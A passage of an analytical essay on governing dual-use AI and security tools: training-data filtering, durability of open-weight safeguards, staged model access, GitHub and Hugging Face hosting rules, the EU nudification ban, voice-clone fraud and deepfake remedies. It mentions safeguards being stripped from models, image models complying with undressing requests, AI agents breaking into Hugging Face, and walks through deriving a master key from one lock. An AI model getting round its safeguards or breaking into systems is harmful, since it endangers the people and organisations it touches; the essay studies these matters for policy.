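A more durable approach is to prevent the model from learning harmful material. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the data they used to train several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, using 300 million tokens, which was over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Removing the documents did not reduce the models' abilities in unrelated subjects.

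This is encouraging, but doing the same for exploits would be difficult. Knowledge about a particular weapon comes from a limited set of documents, whereas Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general progress in coding and reasoning, according to Carlini and colleagues. A developer that removed everything useful for finding flaws from the training data would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming and writing patches. Filtering may work better for image models, since a developer can leave out sexual images and still have a useful product.

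Researchers also have trouble telling whether a safeguard is durable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined safeguards whose inventors had reported them to be tamper-resistant, and found that small changes to the tests could make the same safeguard look strong or weak. A developer whose own few attacks fail has learned little about what a determined user will manage over a year.

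The position had not changed much by 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts, judged that open models' safeguards were easier to remove and that nobody could recall the models after release. Safeguards for hosted models seem to have improved more. In May, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards good enough for a model like Mythos Preview. By September, Fasano and colleagues reported that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 had failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic was testing its own models, so outside tests would be more convincing.

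Releasing weights is also hard to correct because others can train the model further. According to KIberblick, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its entire improvement came from later training. With that training, Z.ai more than doubled the model's score on a test of writing exploits. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough skill and computing power could have tried to do the same. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to publish therefore has to consider what others may later turn it into, as well as what it can do on the day of release.

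The remaining option is better defence. Software makers can patch faster, and companies can limit the damage from unpatched flaws by requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping detailed logs and closing off systems that don't need to be reachable from the internet. These measures work against human attackers and any model, including unreleased ones.

### Who should choose the first users

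Anthropic chose its own partners for Project Glasswing, and Z.ai did the same for GLM-5.3. In a proposal published by Aspen Digital, four employees of Comcast, an American cable and internet company, argue that individual developers should not make such decisions. They call their alternative Responsible Advanced Access and model it on coordinated disclosure.

Garg, Chernow and their two co-authors see three dangers in leaving the choice to developers. A developer doesn't know all the software that power grids or telephone networks depend on, so it may overlook whole industries. Companies that get early access gain an advantage over competitors, and those left out can't tell whether it was because of risk, relevance or personal connections. If developers act separately, they may release capabilities faster than defenders can use them.

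They want public rules that specify who is eligible, what participants must do in return, the order in which they get access, who coordinates the process, and who sets and enforces the terms. They think existing American bodies could convene the process without new licensing laws.

The comparison with coordinated disclosure helps up to a point. Public rules would at least let people see who benefits from early access and why. But a person who finds a flaw rarely has to choose whom to tell, because the flaw is in somebody's product. Ines's report could only go to Larkpage's maker. A model that finds flaws in any program could go to almost anyone, so somebody has to rank hospitals, banks and browser makers against one another, which is difficult even if public criteria make the ranking easier to challenge.

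The proposal would also take time that may not be available. A committee that needed three months to agree on the first participants for Mythos Preview would have used up more than half of the 143 days. Agreeing on the list before the next model exists would be more practical. Comcast would probably qualify for early access, so its employees' argument that infrastructure operators should be eligible deserves some scrutiny, though this interest doesn't make their criticism of private selection wrong.

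*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing information about a model before sharing the model itself. A developer or outside researcher who discovered a dangerous capability in a model would report it to a central coordinator, which would assess the report and pass it to the government agencies and companies best able to prepare. CERT/CC does something similar for software flaws.

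An early warning of this kind could reach many more organisations than a programme like Glasswing and helps attackers less, but it is also much less useful to each recipient. A software maker told in March that a model can now find old flaws in browsers has a reason to hire people and speed up its updates, but it still doesn't know where the flaws are. The two proposals would work well together, with a warning for everyone who might be affected and early access for those who can use it to make repairs that protect many others.

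### The open shield

The central question in the dispute over GLM-5.3 was whether defenders without special access are better off when everyone has the model. Z.ai argued that they are, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and that there must also be an "open shield". It offered to scan the public code of open-source projects for free. On 17 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models whose cyber skills are at or near the state of the art.

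Both companies were defending the way they do business. Z.ai attracts users by publishing weights, and OpenAI sells access to hosted models. OpenAI was also in an awkward position, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and Hugging Face had used one of Z.ai's open models to investigate.

Z.ai's case is strongest for the organisations that vetted programmes leave out. If hundreds of thousands of organisations need advanced tools and about 200 have joined Project Glasswing, most defenders have to use something else. But Z.ai can also help them without open weights, through its free scanning service. A small project, which probably doesn't have the computers to run GLM-5.3 itself, can get its code checked by a hosted model that Z.ai controls.

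Lawfare, by contrast, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends that governments improve the security of public and private systems to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. The advice is sensible, but delay is still useful. Attackers will get the model eventually, and every month before they do gives defenders time to install more patches. Lawfare's argument is stronger against delays during which nobody repairs anything.

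By 6 October, 39 days after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited in the hosting company Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but misuse of open weights is hard to detect, and investigators who find a well-made exploit often can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

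## What hosting platforms and laws forbid

People who publish code or model weights usually put them on someone else's website. The best-known hosts are GitHub for code and Hugging Face for models. These companies can remove a file against its author's wishes, so their rules affect how easily other people can get it. GitHub wrote its current rule on exploits after a dispute over one file in March 2021.

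### ProxyLogon

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft released emergency patches for four flaws in Exchange Server, a program that many organisations use to run their email. Researchers called the flaws ProxyLogon. Hafnium, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had been exploiting them since January, and at least nine other hacking groups had followed, according to a news report that Packet Storm (2021) republished. Attackers had infected as many as 100,000 servers. On 9 March the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that 125,000 servers were still unpatched.

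The next day Nguyen Jang, a researcher in Vietnam, put a proof of concept on GitHub and explained in an article how it worked. He had found the flaws by reverse-engineering the patch, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). His code was apparently the first public ProxyLogon exploit that mostly worked, and an attacker had to change only a few things to use it. GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018, removed it about six hours later.

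Dave Kennedy, who founded the security company TrustedSec, was appalled that Microsoft had removed from GitHub a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's own, already patched product. Other critics said GitHub did not remove exploits for other companies' products. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who had halted WannaCry, replied that he had seen GitHub do so, and he doubted that Microsoft was involved. But The Record reported that Microsoft's security team had intervened. GitHub said only that it had acted on reports that the code exploited a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were already using. Outsiders could not check whether GitHub had decided alone, which is a good reason for a host to have a written rule.

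People also disagreed about whether Nguyen should have published the code. He said it would prompt organisations to patch. CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also thought exploit code could push them to do so. Others answered that some small organisations could not patch quickly even under pressure. Hutchins called it reckless to release the code while more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched. Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary wanted researchers to study exploits privately and publish defensive advice instead. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero regretted that nobody could share such tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but he thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

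Nguyen's reason seems weak in this case. Microsoft had already written the patch, the FBI and CISA had issued warnings, and ten groups were breaking into servers. An administrator who had ignored all that was unlikely to respond to a file on GitHub. The groups already attacking didn't need Nguyen's code, so it mainly helped criminals who had no exploit of their own. He could have sent it directly to the companies that write detection rules.

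The removal probably achieved little as well. Copies stayed on archive sites, and GitHub later let Nguyen and others upload the code again. The security company Tenable complained in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers shared it on underground forums. But professionals and determined attackers could both find it, so the removal at most delayed people who looked only on GitHub.

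### GitHub's rule on exploits

In April 2021, GitHub's chief security officer proposed a rule that distinguished "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" stored for security research (Hanley, 2021, *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*). Many researchers feared the rule would do harm, and one asked how Metasploit's owners would feel about being removed from GitHub, since attackers regularly use Metasploit.

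GitHub changed the text in response and adopted it that June. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* lists the main changes: the rule now explicitly permits dual-use security code, GitHub assumes that people who post it mean well, and anyone whose code GitHub restricts can appeal.

GitHub's current policy still follows this plan. It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict access to a dual-use file to disrupt an attack that is delivering the file through GitHub. It usually does this by requiring people to log in to see the file. GitHub removes files only as a last resort and tries to make any restriction temporary. It also recommends that authors label dangerous code and give a contact address for complaints.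 GitHub treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, differently because people use npm mainly to install and run code rather than to study it.

Under this text, GitHub would have trouble justifying its removal of Nguyen's code. It removed the code because attackers were exploiting the flaw, but it did not say that they were getting the exploit from GitHub. The rule is therefore narrower than its critics feared, although Tenable still wanted Microsoft to delete every provision that could restrict dual-use code.

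Suppose Ines keeps her mail-server exploit on GitHub. One gang releases a worm that downloads the file from her page each time it reaches a new server. GitHub can require a login, which the worm doesn't have, and this stops the attack until the gang finds another source. A second gang downloads the file once and builds it into its own worm. This attack does just as much damage, but the worm doesn't download anything from GitHub, so the rule doesn't restrict Ines's page. That is sensible, because taking the page down wouldn't stop the second worm.

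Hugging Face's policy judges models by their purpose, and forbids those designed to gain unauthorised access or to generate malicious code. A rule against active harm would allow every stored model, however dangerous, because weights do no harm while they are only stored, and whoever downloads them can run them where Hugging Face can't see what they do.

It is unclear how Hugging Face applies this. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site had more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. It left up another version by the same person, also without safeguards, and other people's models advertised for attacks. The makers of one of those models said that it had produced working ransomware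 in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the one version of GLM-5.3.

A moderator who judges a model by its name is relying on what the uploader wants people to think it is for, and the uploader can change the name in a minute without changing what the model can do. Defenders may also want such a model, as Hugging Face did after its own break-in. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing safeguards, says that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and handing finished copies to everyone. His point applies strongly to novices, who gain most from skipping a technical step, but banning only the models with incriminating names would hardly inconvenience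 them.

### From exploits to sexual deepfakes

GitHub first dealt with sexual deepfake tools under a rule about obscenity rather than consent. In 2019 it disabled a project based on DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images from photographs of women, and told Motherboard that it did not condone posting sexually obscene content.

GitHub proposed a rule on deepfake tools in April 2024. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (GitHub, 2024) gives several reasons, including that year's elections, well-known cases of sexual deepfakes and a wave of proposed laws. Campaigners had also been pressing the company. Shortly before the proposal, NCOSE (2024), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, wrote to GitHub that it had found a 20% increase in repositories for undressing people in pictures. The timing suggests that the letter influenced the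 proposal but doesn't prove it.

GitHub's current rule forbids projects that are designed to make sexually explicit media of people without their consent, or that encourage or suggest doing so. The same rule covers sexual material involving minors and violent extremist propaganda. GitHub judges a project by its configuration, marketing and documentation, the sites it links to, and the help its developers give users.

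GitHub staff said their policy on exploits had informed their policy on sexual deepfake software, but the exploit rule depends on whether somebody is using GitHub in an attack. A person who makes a sexual deepfake downloads the program once and runs it at home, so GitHub would never see an attack to interrupt. It therefore had to judge what a project is for. The case for tolerating exploit code is also stronger, because exploits become less useful as people install patches, while a program that undresses people in photographs still works years later.

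In the public discussion of GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one user pointed out that GitHub had exempted general image generators such as Stable Diffusion, although people commonly use them for deepfakes. GitHub answered that removing projects built for abuse would still significantly limit the supply of tools "configured for harm to a mass audience". This is a fair defence if most abusers want something that works immediately, though people with some skill will manage without such tools.

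The rule had a modest effect on DeepFaceLab, a popular program for swapping faces in videos. Its developer announced in the discussion that GitHub would remove the project in three days. GitHub then explained that the project could stay, with its code unchanged, if he made a few edits, chiefly deleting links to a site that distributed sexual deepfakes. The developer argued that driving such projects underground would leave researchers with nothing to train deepfake detectors on. He also said he would sell his next improvement privately instead of publishing it, which would keep it from researchers but not from his paying customers.

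Developers of such tools can influence abuse in small ways even when they publish the code. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed contributors to an open-source deepfake project for *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*. The contributors thought an open-source licence gave them little control over what others did with their work, and some saw the technology as inevitable. But they could set rules for their own forums and refuse to help people who wanted to make pornography. GitHub considers such conduct when it applies its rule, which gives developers a reason to continue it.

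### Models of real people

Much of the trade in deepfake tools is in LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a general image model to reproduce a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined the descriptions of publicly downloadable models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found nearly 35,000 that imitated real people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since late 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models, and many were plainly meant for making sexual images, which the sites' terms forbade.

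Making one took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer, so an abuser with the right equipment doesn't need Civitai. But the download figures suggest that many people preferred to use somebody else's work, so a platform can inconvenience them by removing it.

Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, sexual or not. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. The ban means Civitai does not have to judge what each model is for, but it also covers models made for satire. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models.

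Users had started copying the models before the deadline. By July, more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploaders gave them bland names such as "Test model", so a moderator who searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found them. The uploaders also kept an index on another website that listed whom each model imitated.

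The copies amounted to about a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, though others may have resurfaced elsewhere. Civitai's ban thus seems to have reduced availability more than GitHub's removal of Nguyen's exploit did, perhaps because there were so many files to copy and less demand for each. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes as a result.

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, but 404 Media found nothing in its policy against models that merely imitate a real person. When journalists reported clearly sexual models, the company removed some but left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Almost a year later, in June 2026, one user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics, according to Transformer's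 *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Hugging Face's rules cover these files, but the company has mostly left it to others to find them.

Hugging Face also runs models. Its "Spaces" are web pages where visitors can try a model without installing anything, often using Hugging Face's own computers. In those cases, Hugging Face is much more like the provider of a hosted model than a library. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested how well these pages prevented abuse.

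Researchers first had a language model read the source code of the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task. Only 3% had any check on the images or videos they produced, and none checked what users asked for or uploaded. The researchers then asked each of nine models that powered leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied with the first request, which was plainly worded.

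Finally, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of which were sexual. About 655 requests, or 83% of the sexual ones, were to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. Almost all of these people were women, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.

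Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a minimum because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, because people who got an error message might have reworded their request and tried again, and people whom other services had turned away may have gathered on pages like these. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the pictures showed real people. But even if the true share were half as large, sexual use of such pages would be too common for Hugging Face to treat as a rare accident.

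The researchers used coordinated disclosure, telling Hugging Face about their findings before publishing, and considered whether the publicity would attract more abusers. This approach suited Spaces because Hugging Face runs those pages and could add a filter to them, whereas it can do nothing about a LoRA that someone has already downloaded. France's commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, then referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

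### Older laws against hacking tools

Governments tried to ban dangerous software long before they began regulating deepfakes. In August 2007 Germany added section 202c to its criminal code. It punishes people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such a crime. Parliament later raised the maximum prison sentence from one year to two.

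Legislators said they did not intend to punish security testers, but they wrote no exception for them, and few tools have only one purpose. Some researchers acted before courts had interpreted the law. Stefan Esser, who had published a series of flaws in PHP, removed the exploits from his website. The developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped working on it in Germany.

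In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected three complaints against the law, from the head of a security company, a university lecturer and a private computer user. The court held that the law covers a program only if its author wrote or altered it with criminal use in mind, not merely because it is suitable for crime. This intention must also be visible from outside, for example in the program's design or advertising. GitHub applies a similar test to deepfake tools.

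The ruling was good news for researchers, but it came almost two years after some had withdrawn their work. Nobody counted how many projects disappeared, so the evidence is a handful of cases. They suggest that a vague ban can discourage research even if nobody is convicted, and that it discourages careful people first.

China's rules, in force since 1 September 2021, restrict publication more directly. Software makers must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. People who find a flaw may not publish its details before a patch is available unless the maker and the ministry agree. They also may not publish programs made specifically to exploit flaws, or share unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the maker. A researcher in Nguyen's position would have broken the rule on exploits even though Microsoft had already released a patch.

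Alibaba Cloud was one of the first companies penalized, even though its employee had followed the usual norms of coordinated disclosure. In November 2021 Chen Zhaojun privately reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, to the library's maintainers. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

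The duty to report also gives the Chinese state a supply of unpatched flaws. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* judged that this had probably contributed to an increase in attacks by Chinese state groups using unknown flaws. Such a link is hard to prove from outside, but the risk is plain, because a rule that keeps exploits from the public protects users only if whoever receives them instead wants the flaws fixed.

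### The European ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began banning AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban also covers video and sound. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions, which forbid a provider to put a system on the market if it is intended to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result that people can reproduce without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

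The second situation covers general image models, which GitHub exempts.

| Tool | GitHub's rules | European ban |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit published for research | Allowed | Not covered |
| General image model that reliably refuses to undress real people | Allowed | Allowed |
| General image model that readily undresses them | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Tool advertised for undressing people without their consent | Forbidden | Forbidden |

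The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says in its preamble that suitable measures could include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Developers may still build models that are technically able to make such images. If users get round the safeguards, the provider must respond in ways that are reasonable given how it distributes the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases as a case to consider. An open model's developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so its duties are uncertain.

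It is also unclear how the ban applies to LoRAs, which are add-ons to a model. Suppose a developer publishes an image model that blocks requests to undress people, and a stranger publishes a LoRA that makes it comply. The developer is probably not liable if loading the LoRA counts as a significant technical change, but it may not count, since some programs can do it in a few clicks. The stranger clearly intends the harm but may not be covered, because the ban applies to AI systems and a LoRA is only part of one. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) urged the EU to make the ban cover misuse of open-weight models. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

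For researchers, the European ban is more carefully written than section 202c was. The preamble recognises that testers may have a defence under national law when they check whether a system produces child abuse material. For images of adults, testers can avoid the ban by using pictures that show no identifiable person, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did. Researchers studying deepfakes of real people can ask those people for consent. Tests on material that abusers have already made remain difficult, and much depends on how national authorities treat such tests.

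A large company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky notes, the limit is whichever is lower, so a site with an annual turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. The operators of such sites are often small and based outside the EU, and they may not pay the fine.

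Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban took effect, and that millions of people in the EU were visiting them. One day is far too short to judge a law, although the sites' operators had known the date for months. Some of the sites may have added safeguards, but Mantzarlis could not verify any.

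Shultz and colleagues also describe "gateway" pages, which show a woman's portrait and biography beside a link to a tool that could digitally undress her. They found such pages for 22 members of the European Parliament. Because these pages contain no AI system, they wanted the ban extended to cover them. GitHub, by contrast, had objected to DeepFaceLab's links but took no action against its code.

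On the first day of the EU ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how nudification apps reach users through their services (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Unlike most operators of nudification sites, these companies have European offices and a great deal to lose. Civitai gave in to similar pressure from its payment processors, after its own terms had done little for years to keep such models off the site.

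## Whether a social harm can be patched

The European ban restricts who may supply tools for making fake sexual pictures, but even if everyone obeyed it, such a picture could still humiliate the person it shows. A software patch removes the weakness that an exploit relies on, and people who publish exploit code expect publication to bring the patch sooner. Publishing a voice-cloning tool could have the same benefit only if there is a remedy that publication could speed up.

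### Five tests for a patch

Larkpage's patch, which added one comparison to the program, passes five tests:

1. It removes the weakness. A malicious picture file can no longer make the program run its author's instructions.
2. It costs little. Programmers write it in days, and users restart the program.
3. It spreads from a central point. The company writes it once and sends it to every customer.
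4. It keeps the useful function. People can still open their pictures.
5. It stays effective when attackers adapt. Someone who knows exactly how the patch works still cannot use the flaw.

Most real patches come close to passing all five tests, but some fail one. The October patch for PHP failed the fifth when a new flaw reopened the same route of attack. The patches for the processor flaw Meltdown slowed some computers, which counts against them on the fourth.

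Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that remedies for AI misuse will work as well. AI automates human activities such as speaking and writing, so its misuse tends to exploit the way people deal with one another. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud relied on people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. This habit is useful and almost never misleads people, and no company can change it with a software update.

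Some AI researchers proposed simply warning society that more of what people read would be fake. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that constant suspicion is a burden and may lead people to distrust true information as well. They accept that many kinds of misuse will have some remedy, and claim only that the weaknesses that misuse exploits will be harder to patch on average. Because individual harms can differ from the average, each remedy needs to be examined separately.

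### Master keys

Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, published a flaw in master-key systems in 2003. His case falls between software and social habits, because a complete remedy existed but nobody could distribute it.

In a master-keyed building, each lock opens to its own key and to a master key that opens every door. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, warned that anyone with one lock, its ordinary key, a metal file and fewer than ten blank keys could make the master key, usually in under fifty tries. The method is quick because the attacker can work out one notch at a time. Suppose a key has five notches with ten possible depths each, which allows 100,000 different keys. The attacker copies the ordinary key but varies the first notch until a different depth also opens the lock. That depth belongs to the master key. Repeating this for all five notches takes at most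 45 tries.

An owner who wanted to keep using master keys could limit the damage by giving each floor a separate system. Some lock designs allowed a master key without the flaw, but few buildings used them. Replacing the locks removes the weakness for good, and an attacker cannot adapt to it. But it is expensive, and somebody has to visit every door. The caretaker also has to manage many more keys unless the owner buys one of the rarer designs.

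The patch gap is therefore very long. If owners replaced 5% of the remaining vulnerable systems each year, half would still be in use after about 13.5 years, whereas the owners of the mail servers in the earlier example patched half of theirs in 30 days.

Blaze circulated his finding privately among locksmiths and police for some months, then published it when he saw signs that the details were spreading. Many locksmiths wrote to him angrily. In *Keep it secret, stupid!* (2003), he recalls that most of them said both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. By his account, locksmiths had known for over half a century without warning their customers, who went on buying vulnerable locks while safer designs failed commercially.

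This is good evidence that secrecy can delay a remedy for decades. Publication at least reached people who could act, and Windle's *Key Control Gains New Urgency* advised building managers to review their locks. But it also reached tenants with metal files, who could use the information far sooner than the managers could respond. Publication probably did the most good for people who had not yet bought their next locks.

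### Cloned voices

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, the chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message, apparently from the chief executive of the bank's parent company, asking for urgent transfers to secure a deal abroad. Fraudsters then telephoned to confirm the request, using a cloned voice that Molesini recognised as that of a lawyer he knew, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). They also sent the account details in emails that appeared to come from the lawyer's firm. The fraudsters did not have to break into any computer, because the finance director sent about €95 million on Molesini's instructions, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

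The usual defence is a call-back check, in which the person who receives a request for money hangs up and rings the supposed caller on a number they already have. This works because the recipient chooses the channel. Molesini had three messages that seemed to confirm one another, but the fraudsters controlled all three channels. The real lawyer knew nothing about the deal, so one call to him would have exposed the fraud.

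This check does better on the five tests than Shevlane and Dafoe's argument might suggest. It takes a few minutes, and people can go on trusting familiar voices in ordinary conversation. It also holds up well as voice cloning improves, because even a perfect clone is no use if the victim hangs up and calls the real person. Fraudsters can still hijack a phone number or claim that the person can't take calls, but having to do either makes the fraud harder.

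The check's main failing is that nobody can install it for everyone, so each person has to remember it under pressure. *When your voice is no longer proof* (Seth, 2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who heard what sounded like an acquaintance asking for money for a hospital emergency. He sent 95,990 rupees in less than an hour, and only then made the check by contacting the real acquaintance.

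A company can make call-backs a rule. Its payment system can block any large transfer until a second employee has called a number on file, and the rule has to apply to the chairman too. Call-backs may save the most money in companies. In all of 2025, the FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses from "distress scams", in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, according to SecureWorld's *FBI*. The theft from Fideuram came to about $108 million, over 20 times as much. But many families never report such frauds, and a loss too small to matter much to a bank can ruin a pensioner.

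Retiring voice authentication, which some banks use to verify customers by their speech, comes closer to a real patch. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, but gave it only to a few partners. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI urged institutions to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information.

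A bank can drop voice logins once, for all its customers. A better voice clone is then useless for logging in, although thieves may turn to stolen passwords instead. The change mainly burdens customers who find speaking easier than typing or reading a screen. ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) rejects the idea as "misguided and incorrect", but ValidSoft sells voice authentication. A bank that kept voice logins and added a detector for synthetic speech would have to update the detector for every new model.

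Even this remedy has spread slowly. In July 2025, sixteen months after OpenAI's warning, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authorisation to move large sums.

### Sexual deepfakes

A call-back protects the person a fraudster is trying to deceive. A sexual deepfake harms the person in the picture even if nobody is deceived. Pupils, for example, may share a picture of a classmate even when they know it is fake. The available remedies therefore deal mostly with copies of the picture.

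One is image matching. StopNCII.org, a free service run by a British charity, lets an adult victim compute a hash of a picture on their own device. Only the hash goes to the participating companies, which compare it with the pictures their users upload. This kind of hash stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, unlike the hashes in Anthropic's ledger of flaws, which change completely if the text changes at all.

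Suppose each hash has 64 digits, each either 0 or 1, and a company blocks any picture whose hash differs from a hash on its list in at most six places. A compressed copy that differs in two places is blocked, while a heavily cropped one that differs in 15 gets through. The company could raise the limit to 15, but it would then block more innocent pictures.

Hash matching takes little effort, and a single report can protect the victim on many sites. It fails when the attacker makes a new picture. A victim can list all the real photographs a former partner has to leak, but someone with an image model can produce another fake in a minute, and its hash will match nothing on the list. The decoy pages on Hugging Face received about 655 requests for such pictures in one week. If the pages had worked, almost every request would have produced an image that no company had on file.

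The other remedy is a duty to remove images. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including realistic fakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

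The 48 hours begin when the victim complains, which can be long after the upload. Suppose the rate at which people view a picture halves every 24 hours, and the victim finds and reports it after one day. If the platform uses its full 48 hours, the picture comes down three days after upload, when it has already had about 88% of the views it would ever have received if left up. Removing it within two hours of the report lowers that share to about 53%, and blocking it at upload through image matching lowers it to zero.

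The Act therefore shortens the harm, and a platform that removes pictures faster shortens it much more. Removal can also prevent some later harm if the platform adds the picture to a matching list. But the duty to search covers only identical copies, so the victim has to find any new fake and start the process again.

Removal duties also put lawful material at risk. The Act legally protects a platform that removes a picture in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful, while a platform that wrongly keeps one faces enforcement by the regulator. The EFF and other critics warned that people would exploit this to suppress journalism or criticism. Software patches rarely have this problem, because nobody gains by installing one on a program that doesn't need it.

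### Deezer's detector

Detectors are meant to recognise synthetic material of any kind, including new items that image matching can't recognise. One of the best-documented successes is at Deezer, a French music streaming service.

Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, when it introduced its detector, and more than 50,000 a day by that November, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). By October 2026 the number was nearly 90,000, or more than half of all uploads on peak days. But Wendel reports for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that these tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams.

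The detector looks for mostly inaudible traces that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer labels the albums it catches and keeps their tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. It also looks for fraudulent streams, in which someone uses a program to play a track repeatedly to collect royalties, and refuses to pay for them. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If 85% were, genuine listening to such music made up only about 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

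Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI tracks' low share of streams to their exclusion from recommendations. That is probably part of the explanation, but most new tracks by unknown musicians also attract few listeners, and AI tracks compete with decades of popular recordings. A better test would compare AI tracks with human-made tracks uploaded on the same days, but Deezer has not published that comparison. According to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026), AI-generated bands have drawn millions of streams on Spotify without telling listeners how they made the music. This supports Deezer's explanation but does not settle the matter, because millions of streams are still a small part of Spotify's total.

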